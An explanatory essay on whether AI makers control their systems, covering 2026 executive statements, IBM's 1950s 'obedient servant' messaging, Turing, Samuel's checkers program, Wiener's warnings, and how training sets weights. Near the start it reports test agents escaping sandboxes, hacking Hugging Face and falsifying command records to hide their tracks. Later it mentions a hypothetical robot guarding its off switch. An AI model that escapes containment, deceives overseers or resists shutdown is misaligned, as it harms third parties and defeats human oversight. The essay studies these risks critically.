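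Many critics think the warnings are marketing, because a product that might threaten humanity must be very powerful, and customers and investors pay for power. When other executives warned of doom in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). But LeCun, who also dislikes the warnings, told Forlini that they were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", because they terrify the public. He thinks Amodei believes what he says and is "deluded". These criticisms are hard to reconcile, since warnings are unlikely to be a sales trick if they put customers off, and people using a sales trick wouldn't be deluded. A company can also have a selfish reason to say something true. Clark asked his listeners to force companies to publish what they know about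 misaligned systems, meaning those that pursue something their makers didn't intend, which would let outsiders judge the warnings on the evidence.

### After the summer of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. This didn't change LeCun's view. He told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He said the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

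LeCun is right that the sandboxes should have held. But OpenAI had asked the agents to get a high score on a test, not to break into another company. They did what they were asked in the same sense that the boat did. When LeCun blames the sandbox, he is also relying on operational control to make up for missing behavioural control, which is less reassuring than saying that designers set the machine's goals.

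Huang's language became much firmer between August and October. In August he said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, and in September he told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He also called such predictions irresponsible and unscientific (CBS News, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). By mid-October he was saying that agents can be contained and that AI is "completely in our control" (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity*).

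Huang was touring Europe at the time to promote open-source models. The makers of such models don't control other people's copies, so "our" can't mean the makers. He also said that society shouldn't tolerate cybersecurity incidents involving AI. That standard is sensible, but agents had broken into Hugging Face three months earlier, which is hard to reconcile with complete control.

Suleyman changed his mind about whether AI could become deceptive without being designed to. In the 2025 essay, in a passage PC Gamer quoted, he dismissed the fear that a system could develop deception "without design intent" as "unhelpful and simplistic anthropomorphism". A year later, in the essay on model welfare, he wrote that the Hugging Face agents had falsified records of their commands to cover their tracks, and that they were able to "coordinate, deceive, escape, and self-sacrifice". The agents had been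 told to maximise a test score. He still called AI hollow, which is consistent with accepting that it can behave this way.

In the same week, he published a code of conduct for Microsoft's models and called on AI labs to show outsiders how capable their systems are. "We don't want to create something that we can't control", he told Herrera (2026) in *Microsoft AI chief*. He wouldn't discuss the estimate by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger that AI has more than a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, except to say that it wasn't a helpful way to look at the matter. By then Altman, who had once recommended the word "tool", was hinting at a joint safety effort among the labs.

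Suleyman has since softened a little on rights, and would consider them for AI if he saw evidence that it was conscious (Landymore, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*). He has become stricter about control. At the end of November he told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it" (The News International, 2026, *Microsoft executives draw a red line*). Aligning an AI means making it reliably pursue what people intend.

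## How did computer makers answer talk of "giant brains"?

Long before Sam Altman called GPT-4 a tool and not a creature, newspapers were calling electronic computers brains. Computer makers replied that the machines were obedient servants for dull work. IBM gave this answer most often and had the most money at stake.

### From ENIAC to the giant brain

The US Army and the University of Pennsylvania showed reporters a computer called ENIAC in February 1946. It weighed 30 tons, filled a large room and contained more than 17,000 vacuum tubes, glass devices that did the job of today's transistors. The Army had paid for it to calculate the paths of artillery shells. At the demonstration, ENIAC added 5,000 numbers in a second, then calculated the path of a shell in 20 seconds, 10 seconds less than the shell would have spent in flight. The same calculation took a person with a desk calculator about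 three days.

Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, studied the headlines of 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from that year and the next. The headlines often used words like "brain", "robot" and "wizard". The *Philadelphia Evening Bulletin* ran "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein", and the *New York Post* wrote that ENIAC "Won't Mind the Baby - Yet". In the photographs, people looked small among walls of wires and switches, and Martin thinks they seemed to be serving the machine. Her clippings came from the files of a later lawsuit and may not be typical, but they leave little doubt that the word "brain" caught on within a day.

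The people behind ENIAC objected at once. The War Department cautioned that it was no replacement for "original, creative, human thinking", and John Mauchly, who invented it with Presper Eckert, told the *Baltimore Sun* much the same. When a school pupil wrote to him about algebra that autumn, Mauchly replied that a calculating machine "doesn't know how to do algebra, but only arithmetic", and that a person had to decide which arithmetic it should do. In Britain, the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had tried ENIAC, wrote to *The Times* to complain about its headline "An Electronic Brain".

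So engineers were playing down the machines before there was much of a computer industry. They soon had a commercial interest, though, because Mauchly and Eckert left the university that year to start a computer company. Remington Rand, an office equipment firm, bought the company in 1950 and sold its Univac computers in competition with IBM.

Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance actuary who had seen several of the early machines, gave the idea its lasting name in 1949 with his book *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*. He reasoned that a machine that can calculate, reach conclusions and choose between actions can think, and he predicted that it would "take a load off men's minds". Berkeley was very enthusiastic about computers and had helped found the first professional society for people who worked with them. But he also included a chapter on how society might control thinking machines.

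Magazines then took up the idea, as Ensmenger recounts. *Time* put a Harvard computer on its cover in 1950 and asked, "Can Man Build a Superman?" A few years later *Collier's* asked, "Can a Mechanical Brain Replace You?", and *Fortune* wrote of "office robots" that would "eliminate the human element". By then the worry had shifted from whether a machine could outthink Einstein to whether it could do the reader's job, a more practical fear that computer makers had an answer to.

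### "Completely unimaginative servants"

Thomas J. Watson Jr., IBM's president, said in *The Brain Builders*, a 1955 Time cover story, that IBM's job was to automate "slow and laborious human drudgery". He said industry had long ago put machine power behind the hands of factory workers, and IBM was now doing the same for office workers, with "electric energy in the place of brain power". Time called the machines brains throughout the story, but said they were incapable of creative thought and would free people to do it.

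Watson concedes that computers will take over some of the work people do with their brains, but says it is the boring part. That was good news for an engineer who spent half the week on arithmetic, but it could hardly have comforted a clerk whose whole job was that kind of work.

IBM described the division of work this way for years. For the 1958 Brussels World's Fair, it commissioned the designers Charles and Ray Eames to make *The Information Machine*, a cartoon that presents the computer as the latest in a long line of human tools. In 1967 Jim Henson, the creator of the Muppets, made a short film for IBM, *The Paperwork Explosion*, in which people tell the camera that machines should work and people should think.

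In a magazine for radio and television technicians, Leary (1957) clearly stated a stronger claim than Watson's, that computers only do what people tell them. In *Behind the Giant Brains*, he warned readers not to "romanticize, humanize, or personify" computers, which he called "completely unimaginative servants" that did exactly what they were told unless a tube burned out. He wrote that they were "controlled by the men who make them", as well as by those who operate and program them, and were especially "at the mercy of the men who turn them off" at night.

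This is close to Andreessen's 2023 sentence, with "men" in place of "people". Leary was more careful because he specified which people he meant and mentioned the off switch, which matters if everything else fails. He also explained how the machine makes a decision. A thermostat turns on the heat when the temperature drops below a point somebody has set. A computer likewise compares two numbers and follows one instruction or another depending on which is larger, and a person has chosen what it compares. Leary thought the computer and the thermostat were equally mindless. He said that if a computer ever wrote a symphony, it would be because its programmer knew enough about music to write one without it.

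Leary mentions that one of the big manufacturers kept one of its own computers on the second floor of its New York office. A long-serving employee always called it "the monster on the second floor", and no amount of argument or scientific evidence would make him stop.

Leary's words appeared in a magazine, *Radio & Television News*, and not in a computer maker's brochure. They are therefore evidence that the idea was in general circulation, but not that IBM told its salesmen to repeat it. The salesmen probably did say something similar to nervous customers, but the sentence IT Jungle attributes to them comes from an article published in 2014.

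There is better evidence for the campaign itself. In 2000 Charles Yood, then a doctoral student in history, came across boxes in IBM's corporate archives that held cartoons, press cuttings and press releases about the fear of computers, according to Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*. In one cartoon from the 1950s, a furious boss tells an employee that he isn't paid to think, because the firm has an electronic brain for that. Yood concluded that the industry had to launch a full-scale public relations campaign, including testimony before Congress, to counter the idea that the electronic brain would destroy jobs.

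### Desk Set

The best-known product of IBM's effort is the 1957 romantic comedy *Desk Set*. Spencer Tracy plays Richard Sumner, an efficiency expert who comes to install a computer in a television network's reference library. Katharine Hepburn plays Bunny Watson, who runs the library. She and her staff answer questions such as how much damage the spruce budworm does to American forests each year, and they assume Sumner has come to get rid of them.

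IBM partly sponsored the film, according to Ensmenger. It supplied the equipment on the set, as well as operators and training. The film opens on an IBM showroom, and the camera moves in until a single machine with the company's logo fills the picture. The closing credits thank IBM prominently and look as if one of its machines had printed them.

Sumner's computer, EMERAC, can answer typed questions but is rather limited. When a technician asking about the island of Corfu types "Curfew" by mistake, the computer malfunctions, and Bunny fixes it with a hairpin. Another EMERAC, in the network's payroll department, mistakenly dismisses the entire research staff, the head of the network, and Sumner, who isn't on the payroll.

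These scenes are funny because somebody notices the mistake at once and can easily undo it. They make the idea of a computer taking over the world look silly, which suited IBM. Yet a machine that fires the head of the network is not doing what its owner wants. The film eases the fear that a clever computer will seize power, but it is much less reassuring about putting a stupid one in charge of the payroll.

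The librarians keep their jobs because the network is about to merge with another company and needs them for the extra work, not because of Emmy's limitations. Sumner had promised to keep the merger secret. If the network had wanted to cut staff, even a machine as limited as Emmy might have been good enough to replace them.

Ensmenger notices that the librarians have Bunny to stand up for them, but nobody in the film speaks for the payroll clerks, who have an EMERAC too. Yet the clerks were the ones a computer could have replaced in 1957. No computer of the time could have answered a librarian's questions in ordinary English, whereas payroll was one of the first office jobs that companies gave to computers. General Electric had bought a Univac for that purpose a few years earlier.

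Ensmenger calls *Desk Set* "an unalloyed triumph" for IBM and quotes a reviewer who found automation "plainly no menace to Kate". IBM deserves only part of the credit, because the film adapted a 1955 Broadway play. Lending machines to a film whose story already suits the company is cheaper than writing one, and audiences may trust such a film more than an advertisement.

### Who needed reassuring?

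IBM was becoming very rich. Time put IBM's share of the $2 billion business equipment industry at 25%, or about $500 million a year, and the company's revenue reached roughly $1 billion in 1957. Most of this still came from the older punched-card machines, but the growth was in computers. The 702, a large office computer, rented for $20,000 a month.

Because IBM rented out its machines, it had a reason to keep customers calm after they signed the contract. Unlike a buyer, a renter could send a machine back if its staff wouldn't work with it or its managers lost patience. The Justice Department sued IBM as a monopoly in January 1952, according to the website History of Computer Communications. The suit may have given IBM another reason to present its machines as modest helpers.

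There is little evidence that talk of giant brains hurt sales. When IBM's first large computer, later called the 701, turned out to be expensive to make, the company doubled the planned rent, and customers paid it, to Watson's "total amazement". In February 1955 IBM had orders for 99 of its large office computers, according to an internal analysis, although it had delivered very few and almost none were doing useful work yet. By 1958 businesses were using more than 1,100 of a smaller model, the 650, and a new customer typically waited a year or two for delivery. The reassurance may have helped sales, but the people placing the orders may never have been very frightened.

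Those people were senior managers. At a 1954 round table held by *Dun's Review and Modern Industry*, representatives of office machine companies spoke anonymously about how they sold computers. One said his salesmen wouldn't talk to anybody below the controller, the executive in charge of accounts. Another firm had forbidden its salesmen to use the word "machines", because it wanted them to sell the idea first and show the equipment last. Altman later gave similar advice about the word "tool", though for a different reason.

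Makers had to tell these executives that a computer would save the wages of many clerks, while assuring the clerks that nobody would lose a job. Both could be true if enough clerks left of their own accord, and this is roughly what happened. Yood cites a 1961 government study of 20 companies that had installed large computers. They laid off only nine of the 2,800 employees whose work was affected. But some of the companies moved people to other departments and relied on women leaving when they married or became pregnant, so the jobs could still disappear.

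Ensmenger agrees that computers mostly did not put large numbers of people out of work in these years, and he says managers resisted them more than ordinary workers did. Companies had first thought of the computer as a faster tabulating machine. During the 1950s they began to see it as a way for managers to gather information and control operations, which made it a source of power for whoever ran it. According to Penn State, Yood found that senior executives were reluctant to hand their data to the mostly young computer managers, whom they regarded as upstarts.

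Hearing that a computer only follows orders might comfort a clerk who pictures a robot at her desk. It is less help to a sales manager who suspects that the new computer department will soon decide how much stock he can hold. He never thought the machine had a will of its own, and he wants to know who will give it orders. Leary's list of the men who control a computer includes its makers, operators and programmers, but not the sales manager.

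### Did IBM drop AI research to calm its customers?

Several writers on AI say that IBM went further than advertising and gave up its own research on intelligent machines because it frightened customers. IT Jungle gives the most dramatic version. In the summer of 1956, a small group of researchers met at Dartmouth College for a workshop on what one of them, John McCarthy, had named artificial intelligence. In IT Jungle's account, customers were so alarmed that orders for the 701 stopped coming in, and IBM announced that it was suspending AI research and sent its salesmen out to say that computers only do what people program them to do.

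This can't be right as stated. IBM built only 19 Model 701 computers, and Time reported that it had delivered 19 by 1955, the year before the workshop. IBM therefore had no 701 orders left to lose, and demand for its newer models was growing quickly.

Daniel Crevier's 1993 history, *AI: The Tumultuous Search for Artificial Intelligence*, gives a better version. In the later 1950s IBM's researchers wrote programs that played chess and checkers (draughts) and proved theorems in geometry, and *The New York Times* and *Scientific American* covered such work. Shareholders then asked Watson Jr. why the company was spending research money on "frivolous matters", while its marketing staff noticed that customers were afraid of "thinking machines". According to Crevier, IBM ended its AI programme and began to insist that computers could only do what they were told.

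The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) supports part of this. Nathaniel Rochester, the chief designer of IBM's 701, was one of four people who proposed the Dartmouth workshop, and IBM welcomed McCarthy to its laboratories afterwards. McCarthy thought the company "looked like a good bet" to pursue AI vigorously. IBM's interest then cooled, and an internal report from about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for the field. But IBM continued its work on checkers and chess, so "ended" is too strong. The council's account of the report doesn't mention nervous customers or annoyed shareholders. The council also relied mainly on published work and interviews, and noted that few histories of AI have drawn on original records.

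Pamela McCorduck, who wrote one of the first histories of AI, gives another version of the story in *This Could Be Important* (2019). She remembers first hearing it from Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer behind the checkers program. Samuel blamed Thomas J. Watson Sr., the president's father, and said Watson was worried that loose talk of intelligent computers would scare customers away.

Watson Sr. may well have worried about this, but he died in June 1956, as the Dartmouth workshop was starting. He can't have reacted to the publicity Crevier describes or had any part in the 1960 report. One story also suggests that he wasn't worried. In their obituary of Samuel, McCarthy and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum wrote that Watson Sr. predicted a public demonstration of the checkers program would raise IBM's share price by 15 points, and that it did.

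In *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, the draft of a talk, Samuel (1983) recalled that IBM "did not take kindly" to an engineer wasting company time on checkers, so he did much of the work in his own time. He gave the program a learning feature partly to make it look respectable. He also got computer time by using the program to test new machines, and once ran learning experiments on four of them for most of a night. In that passage he complains about managers who thought games were a waste of money, which is closer to the shareholder objections Crevier describes than to fear among customers.

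The cooling around 1960 is reasonably well documented, but the motive isn't. The evidence that customers' fears led IBM to cut research consists of recollections, which disagree about who was worried and when. Those fears plausibly played a part, since IBM was collecting cartoons about them and paying for films to calm them, but the company could also have decided on its own that checkers wasn't worth the money.

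Whatever happened in 1960, IBM later did more AI research than its advertisements suggested. *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by McCorduck and Feigenbaum, criticised the company's hostility to AI. At a party that April, IBM's head of research, Ralph Gomory, told McCorduck that the company had no bias against AI. He said it had seen little promise in programs that reason with symbols until a few years before, but had done excellent work on robotics and speech recognition. He counted speech recognition as AI because he considered it close enough to understanding speech. The National Research Council also credits IBM's speech group with an enormous contribution.

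A few weeks earlier, a legislative assistant in Washington had told McCorduck that IBM had approved heavy government spending on new computers on condition that nobody called them AI machines. She didn't tell Gomory this. She also forgot to mention the full-page advertisements she remembered from about 1981, in which IBM assured the public that computers were big dumb machines that could never think. She came to believe that Gomory was right, and that IBM had taken AI very seriously "despite years of advertising to the contrary".

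## Did the computers of the 1950s only do what they were told?

People were saying that computers only follow orders before anyone had built a computer. In the 1830s the English inventor Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that he never finished. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace explained the design to English readers in *Notes by the Translator*. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She was warning against exaggerated hopes, not calming fears. According to the longer passage in Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine*, she even expected the engine to help mathematicians make discoveries, because they would see their formulas in a new light after rearranging them to suit the machine.

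A century later, Douglas Hartree used Lovelace's words to argue against the phrase "electronic brain". *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946), published in The Press early that November, reported a speech in which Admiral Mountbatten promised "a revolution of the mind" and a machine that could play chess. In a letter published in *The Times* on 7 November, Hartree objected that people had to do all the thinking beforehand, when they designed the machine and wrote its instructions. He quoted Lovelace in support in his 1949 book *Calculating Instruments and Machines*.

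Hartree thought computers were important. He said the implications of one planned machine were "so vast that we cannot conceive how they will affect our civilisation", according to Physics Today's *Douglas Hartree*. His objection was partly moral. Gonçalves's *Lady Lovelace's Objection* describes his dispute with Alan Turing, who had designed that machine. In the dispute, Hartree linked the fashion for belittling "human reason" to a path that "leads straight to Nazism".

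### Turing's surprises

In a 1948 report, Turing blamed the belief that machines could only do straightforward, repetitive jobs on the limited machinery in use until about 1940 (quoted in *Machines will think*, Gonçalves, 2020). Language encouraged this belief too, because the Oxford dictionary of the time also applied the word "machine" to a person who obeys rules without intelligence. Someone who had debated the matter with Turing in Manchester quoted this definition against him (*Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Gonçalves, 2024), but a definition that makes "thinking machine" a contradiction is no evidence of what a machine will do.

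In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing answered nine objections to the idea that machines could think, one of which he named after Lovelace. One version of that objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him very often, usually because he had calculated carelessly or guessed what they would do. He expected critics to say that the machine deserved no credit for such surprises. They would have a point, since an alarm clock can surprise someone who has forgotten the time, even though it only does what it was set to do.

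Turing explained why the objection seems so convincing. People wrongly assume that knowing a fact means knowing everything that follows from it. Every possible game of chess follows from rules that a person can learn in an afternoon, but players are still finding new openings after hundreds of years. In the same way, a programmer can know every instruction in a program without knowing what the program will do.

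Turing agreed with Hartree that the machines of the 1940s showed no sign of thinking for themselves, and noted that Hartree had left open whether later ones might. He proposed building a simple machine and teaching it, as people teach a child. He wrote that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so it would be strange to say that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. He pointed out in a footnote that Lovelace's own sentence doesn't contain the word "only".

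### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel was already working on a program that learned to play checkers when Turing died in 1954. He wrote it at IBM, which was then assuring customers that its machines were obedient servants. In his 1959 paper on the results, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel gave a practical reason for wanting machines to learn. Programmers had to specify in "minute and exact detail" how to solve a problem, which was slow and expensive. A program that learned from experience would save them much of this work.

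To choose a move, the program looked at least three moves ahead in most positions, and further if a piece was about to be captured. It assumed that its opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for it. Then it gave each position it might reach a score:

score = piece advantage + (weight 1 × feature 1) + ... + (weight 16 × feature 16)

The piece advantage measured whether the program had more pieces than its opponent, with three ordinary pieces worth as much as two kings. The features were other numbers the program could work out from the board, such as how many squares a player could move to or how many pieces the player had near the centre. Each feature's weight set how much it counted, and a negative weight meant that the feature was a bad sign.

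Samuel specified the rules of checkers, the method of looking ahead, the piece advantage, a list of 38 features that might matter, and the procedure for learning. Through that procedure, the program chose 16 of the features and determined how much weight to give each one and whether it counted for or against a position.

It did this by comparing, after each move, the score it had given the board one move earlier with the score it now got by looking further ahead. If positions in which it held the centre kept turning out better than their earlier scores, it would give more weight to holding the centre. If they kept turning out worse, it would reduce the weight or make it negative. It also regularly dropped the feature that had been least useful and tried another from the list.

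For much of its training, the program played against itself. One player, which Samuel called Alpha, changed its weights during the game, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case small changes had led it into a dead end.

In its first seven games, Samuel's checkers program played at a level described as "extremely poor". After 28 games, people were calling it a better-than-average player. Samuel reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program after only 8 to 10 hours of play. He couldn't have given the program the right weights for the features on his list, because he didn't know them. He had tried and failed to define some of the ideas that expert players seem to use. Some of the features he did list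 had nothing to do with the usual advice about checkers, and he had found them more or less by accident.

The program played better than Samuel, but it wasn't a champion. In 1962 it won a well-known game against Robert Nealey, a strong player. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the win helped give researchers the false impression that checkers was "solved". They mostly ignored the game for the next 25 years. But Samuel admitted in his follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that the program still couldn't outplay the masters.

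It also had some odd weaknesses. Its openings were poor, and after 28 games it still hadn't learned to win one of the standard endings, with two kings against one in a corner. Bad moves by its opponent often made it change its weights for the worse. During some of the later tests, a programming error kept Beta from taking over Alpha's weights, so the computer followed Samuel's program exactly but didn't do what he intended.

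Samuel gave an even better example. As part of the task, he had fixed the rule that having more pieces than the opponent was good, and the program could never change it. If he had put a minus sign in front of the piece advantage by mistake, he wrote, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces. Learning wouldn't have corrected the mistake and would only have made the program better at giving its pieces away.

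### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a December 1959 lecture in Chicago, published in *Science* the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. People took this to mean that a machine's makers would always control it and could change what it was doing whenever they liked. He thought they were wrong, and that the belief had led them to dismiss real dangers.

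His main evidence was checkers programs. He said that after 10 to 20 hours of practice they could beat the people who had written them, and so they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. This is true only in the narrow sense that Samuel couldn't predict or match his program's moves, so he didn't fully control its behaviour. He could still stop the game at any time, and losing at checkers was not in itself a loss of control.

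Wiener made a better argument about speed. He accepted that people might in principle be able to understand any machine they built, but argued that they might not do so in time. A driver who notices the danger too late hits the wall even though the brakes work. Wiener compared the owner of such a machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. He also described an automatic factory that makes as many bottles as it can. Its owner could stop it whenever he liked, but he is bankrupt by the time he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

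Wiener also argued that machines would grant wishes literally, as happens in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", where a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. He imagined generals training a machine on war games and then letting it decide when to launch missiles. If the rules for winning the game left out something that mattered to the country, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. He wrote that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they really want.

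Wiener had been making this point for more than ten years. In a 1949 essay that *The New York Times* requested but didn't print, he predicted that machines would do "what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask", according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*. He therefore saw the machines' obedience as part of the danger.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered him in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is "not a genie", doesn't work by magic and "does not possess a will", and that apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Andreessen's remark that AI "has what we design into it" is much the same claim. Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from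 them by following the programmer's rules. In his view, anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

Samuel had reason to object to some of Wiener's language. Wiener had compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters, which suggests that the machine has a will of its own. But neither the bottle factory nor the war machine needs a will of its own. In 1952 Wiener had written that the danger of machines lay not in "an independent will" but in "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel quoted this years later, in a comment praising the paper it came from as level-headed.

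Samuel also concedes more than he seems to have noticed when he refers to "subsidiary intentions," the steps a machine works out for itself toward the goal it was given. When Omohundro's chess robot guards its off switch, that aim follows from the designer's goal by the designer's rules, exactly as Samuel describes, yet the designer would be horrified by it. One misplaced minus sign would have led Samuel's own checkers program to derive a whole strategy for losing.

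Samuel allowed for a possible exception. In the 1959 paper, he had described another approach to learning, which starts with a randomly connected network and trains it by reward and punishment. He thought this approach might one day produce general-purpose learning machines, though he considered the networks people could build at the time far too small. In his reply to Wiener, he accepted that such a network could be unpredictable, and so potentially dangerous, because nobody would know its internal connections. Today's language models are large trained networks, so Samuel's reassurance wouldn't automatically apply to them.

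Samuel's employer, IBM, had an obvious interest in the argument. A newspaper clipping reproduced by Freethink reports the dispute under a headline that begins "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat". Two years later, while still at IBM, Samuel called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He probably meant it, because in 1981, long after he had left the company, he called Wiener's later worries "an almost paranoid obsession" and his fears "largely unjustified" in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. By then computers had been in wide use for decades and had done far more good than harm, so he had some evidence for his view, although few of them had run programs that learned.

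### Every step, but not every result

"Computers only do what they are told" can mean that every step a computer takes follows from its program and the data it receives. In that sense it is true, unless a part breaks. As Burck wrote in *Fortune* in 1964, a computer's conclusions are "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it". This was true of the checkers program too. Someone with a copy of the program, a record of its games and a lot of time could have worked out by hand why each weight had its value.

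The saying can also mean that somebody foresaw, or at least wanted, every result, which is false. Samuel didn't know which features would matter most. During the first 28 games, at least 20 features ranked first at some point, and two returned to first place with their signs reversed. According to a 1977 article in Creative Computing, it is wrong to conclude that a programmer can accurately predict what such a program will do, because this ignores how complex the processing is.

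A customer who is nervous about computers wants to know that the machine won't do anything terrible. He needs to believe that somebody has foreseen what the program will do, or will notice a bad result in time to stop it. Hearing that every step follows from the program doesn't help him, because the same is true of a payroll program that pays everybody twice.

In the 1950s people could often reasonably believe that computers only did what they were told, because clerks could check a payroll program's printout against the old ledgers. Nobody could check Arthur Samuel's checkers program that way, but it took about 30 seconds over each move, reported it with lights and a printer, and could only play checkers. Norbert Wiener was worried about machines that would act faster and do more than play a board game.

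## Do the makers understand the code they own?

Samuel's checkers program used 16 weights at a time, few enough to print on one page. A company that trains a language model owns billions of weights. Its engineers can look up any of them but usually can't say what it is for. This follows from how training works, which can be shown with a single weight.

### How training finds a number

Suppose a programmer wants a computer to answer 6 when someone types 2. She could write an instruction to multiply the input by 3, and if anybody later asked where the 3 came from, she could tell them. Or she could write only

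output = w × input

and leave training to find w, the weight. She then supplies an example, with an input of 2 and a target of 6, and a way of scoring wrong answers. A common choice is the squared error:

error = (output − target)²

If w starts at 1, the output is 2, which is 4 too low, so the error is 16. The computer next works out the slope, meaning how fast the error rises as w increases. The error here is (2w − 6)², and calculus gives its slope as 8w − 24. At w = 1 the slope is −16, so raising w will reduce the error. The updating rule multiplies the slope by a step size, in this case 0.1, and subtracts the result from w:

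new w = old w − 0.1 × slope

The first update takes w from 1 to 2.6, and the computer then repeats the calculation from there.

| Updates so far | w | Output for an input of 2 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 5.84 | 0.0256 |
| 3 | 2.984 | 5.968 | about 0.001 |

Every update removes four-fifths of the remaining distance to 3. The programmer wrote the target, the error formula and the update rule, but nobody wrote the value 3 into the code.

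She could easily have worked that one out herself. With two weights, the result is already harder to foresee. Suppose the output is w₁ × the first input + w₂ × the second, and the computer gets one example, in which both inputs are 1 and the target is 6. Any two weights that add up to 6 will get a perfect score. If both start at 0, training takes them to 3 and 3, but if they start at 4 and 0, it takes them to 5 and 1. For inputs of 2 and 0, the first program outputs 6 and the second outputs 10. Someone who had checked only the training score couldn't have told them apart. A second example would normally be enough to determine both weights, but no set of examples covers everything that people might type into a chatbot.

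Language models learn by the same method. Their output is a probability for every word that might come next, and the error is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right word. If it gave "Paris" a 20% chance after "The capital of France is", the error is about 1.6, and at 90% it would be about 0.1. The computer works out a slope for every weight, adjusts each weight slightly, and goes on to the next piece of text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights, which would take about 5,500 years to read at one per second.

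As with Samuel's program, a complete record of the training would show how each weight got its value but not what the weight does, because its effect depends on billions of other weights. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who runs a company that owns such models, contrasts them with a food delivery app, which lets customers tip the driver because a programmer added that feature. He acknowledges that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows at a precise level why it chooses one word over another.

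He goes too far when he calls this ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Doctors gave patients aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieved pain. But they had learned from experience what it did, and a tablet has much the same effect every time.

Andreessen told Stratechery that AI is matrix multiplication and that textbooks explain the rest. He was right about the multiplication. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this kind of explanation in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on their book's website. They imagine someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds and gets an answer about quantum fields. The answer could be entirely true without explaining how the gears work, which is what the person wanted to know.

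### "Now solved this problem"

Andreessen made a much bolder claim in a written statement to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum on 24 October 2023. People who wanted safety rules often pointed out that AI models are black boxes, meaning nobody can see the reasons for their outputs. Andreessen replied that recent advances by the industry had "now solved this problem". Martin Casado, a partner at his firm, repeated the sentence word for word six weeks later (Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*).

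The firm also made the claim in a letter to President Biden that November and in written evidence to the House of Lords, where it wrote that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz signed the letter to Biden, as did the economist Tyler Cowen and John Carmack, a programmer famous for the game *Doom*, whose startup is trying to build artificial general intelligence. Other signers, according to the Press Herald, were Amjad Masad of Replit, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Tobi Lütke of Shopify. Yann LeCun also signed, which is surprising because he described language models as not controllable in his lecture slides that year.

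Casado's argument that open-source AI is safe without strict regulation relied on the claim. He wrote that when software is open, "thousands, if not millions, of eyes pore over each line" and find the flaws. This is a fair argument about ordinary code, although reviewers missed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used open-source security program, for two years. But a file of weights has no lines of code to read. If researchers couldn't explain what the weights did, his argument wouldn't apply to models.

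None of these documents named the advance. Andreessen may have been thinking of a study Anthropic published about three weeks before his statement, in which researchers identified several thousand patterns that people could interpret in the activity of a small language model. The result was important, but the model had only one layer, compared with 96 in GPT-3.

Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of models, called the claim "massively against the scientific consensus", according to *Lies and deception* (2024), an article that the journalist Garrison Lovely co-wrote. Nanda added that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Leo Gao of OpenAI said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say "we don't understand how neural networks work".

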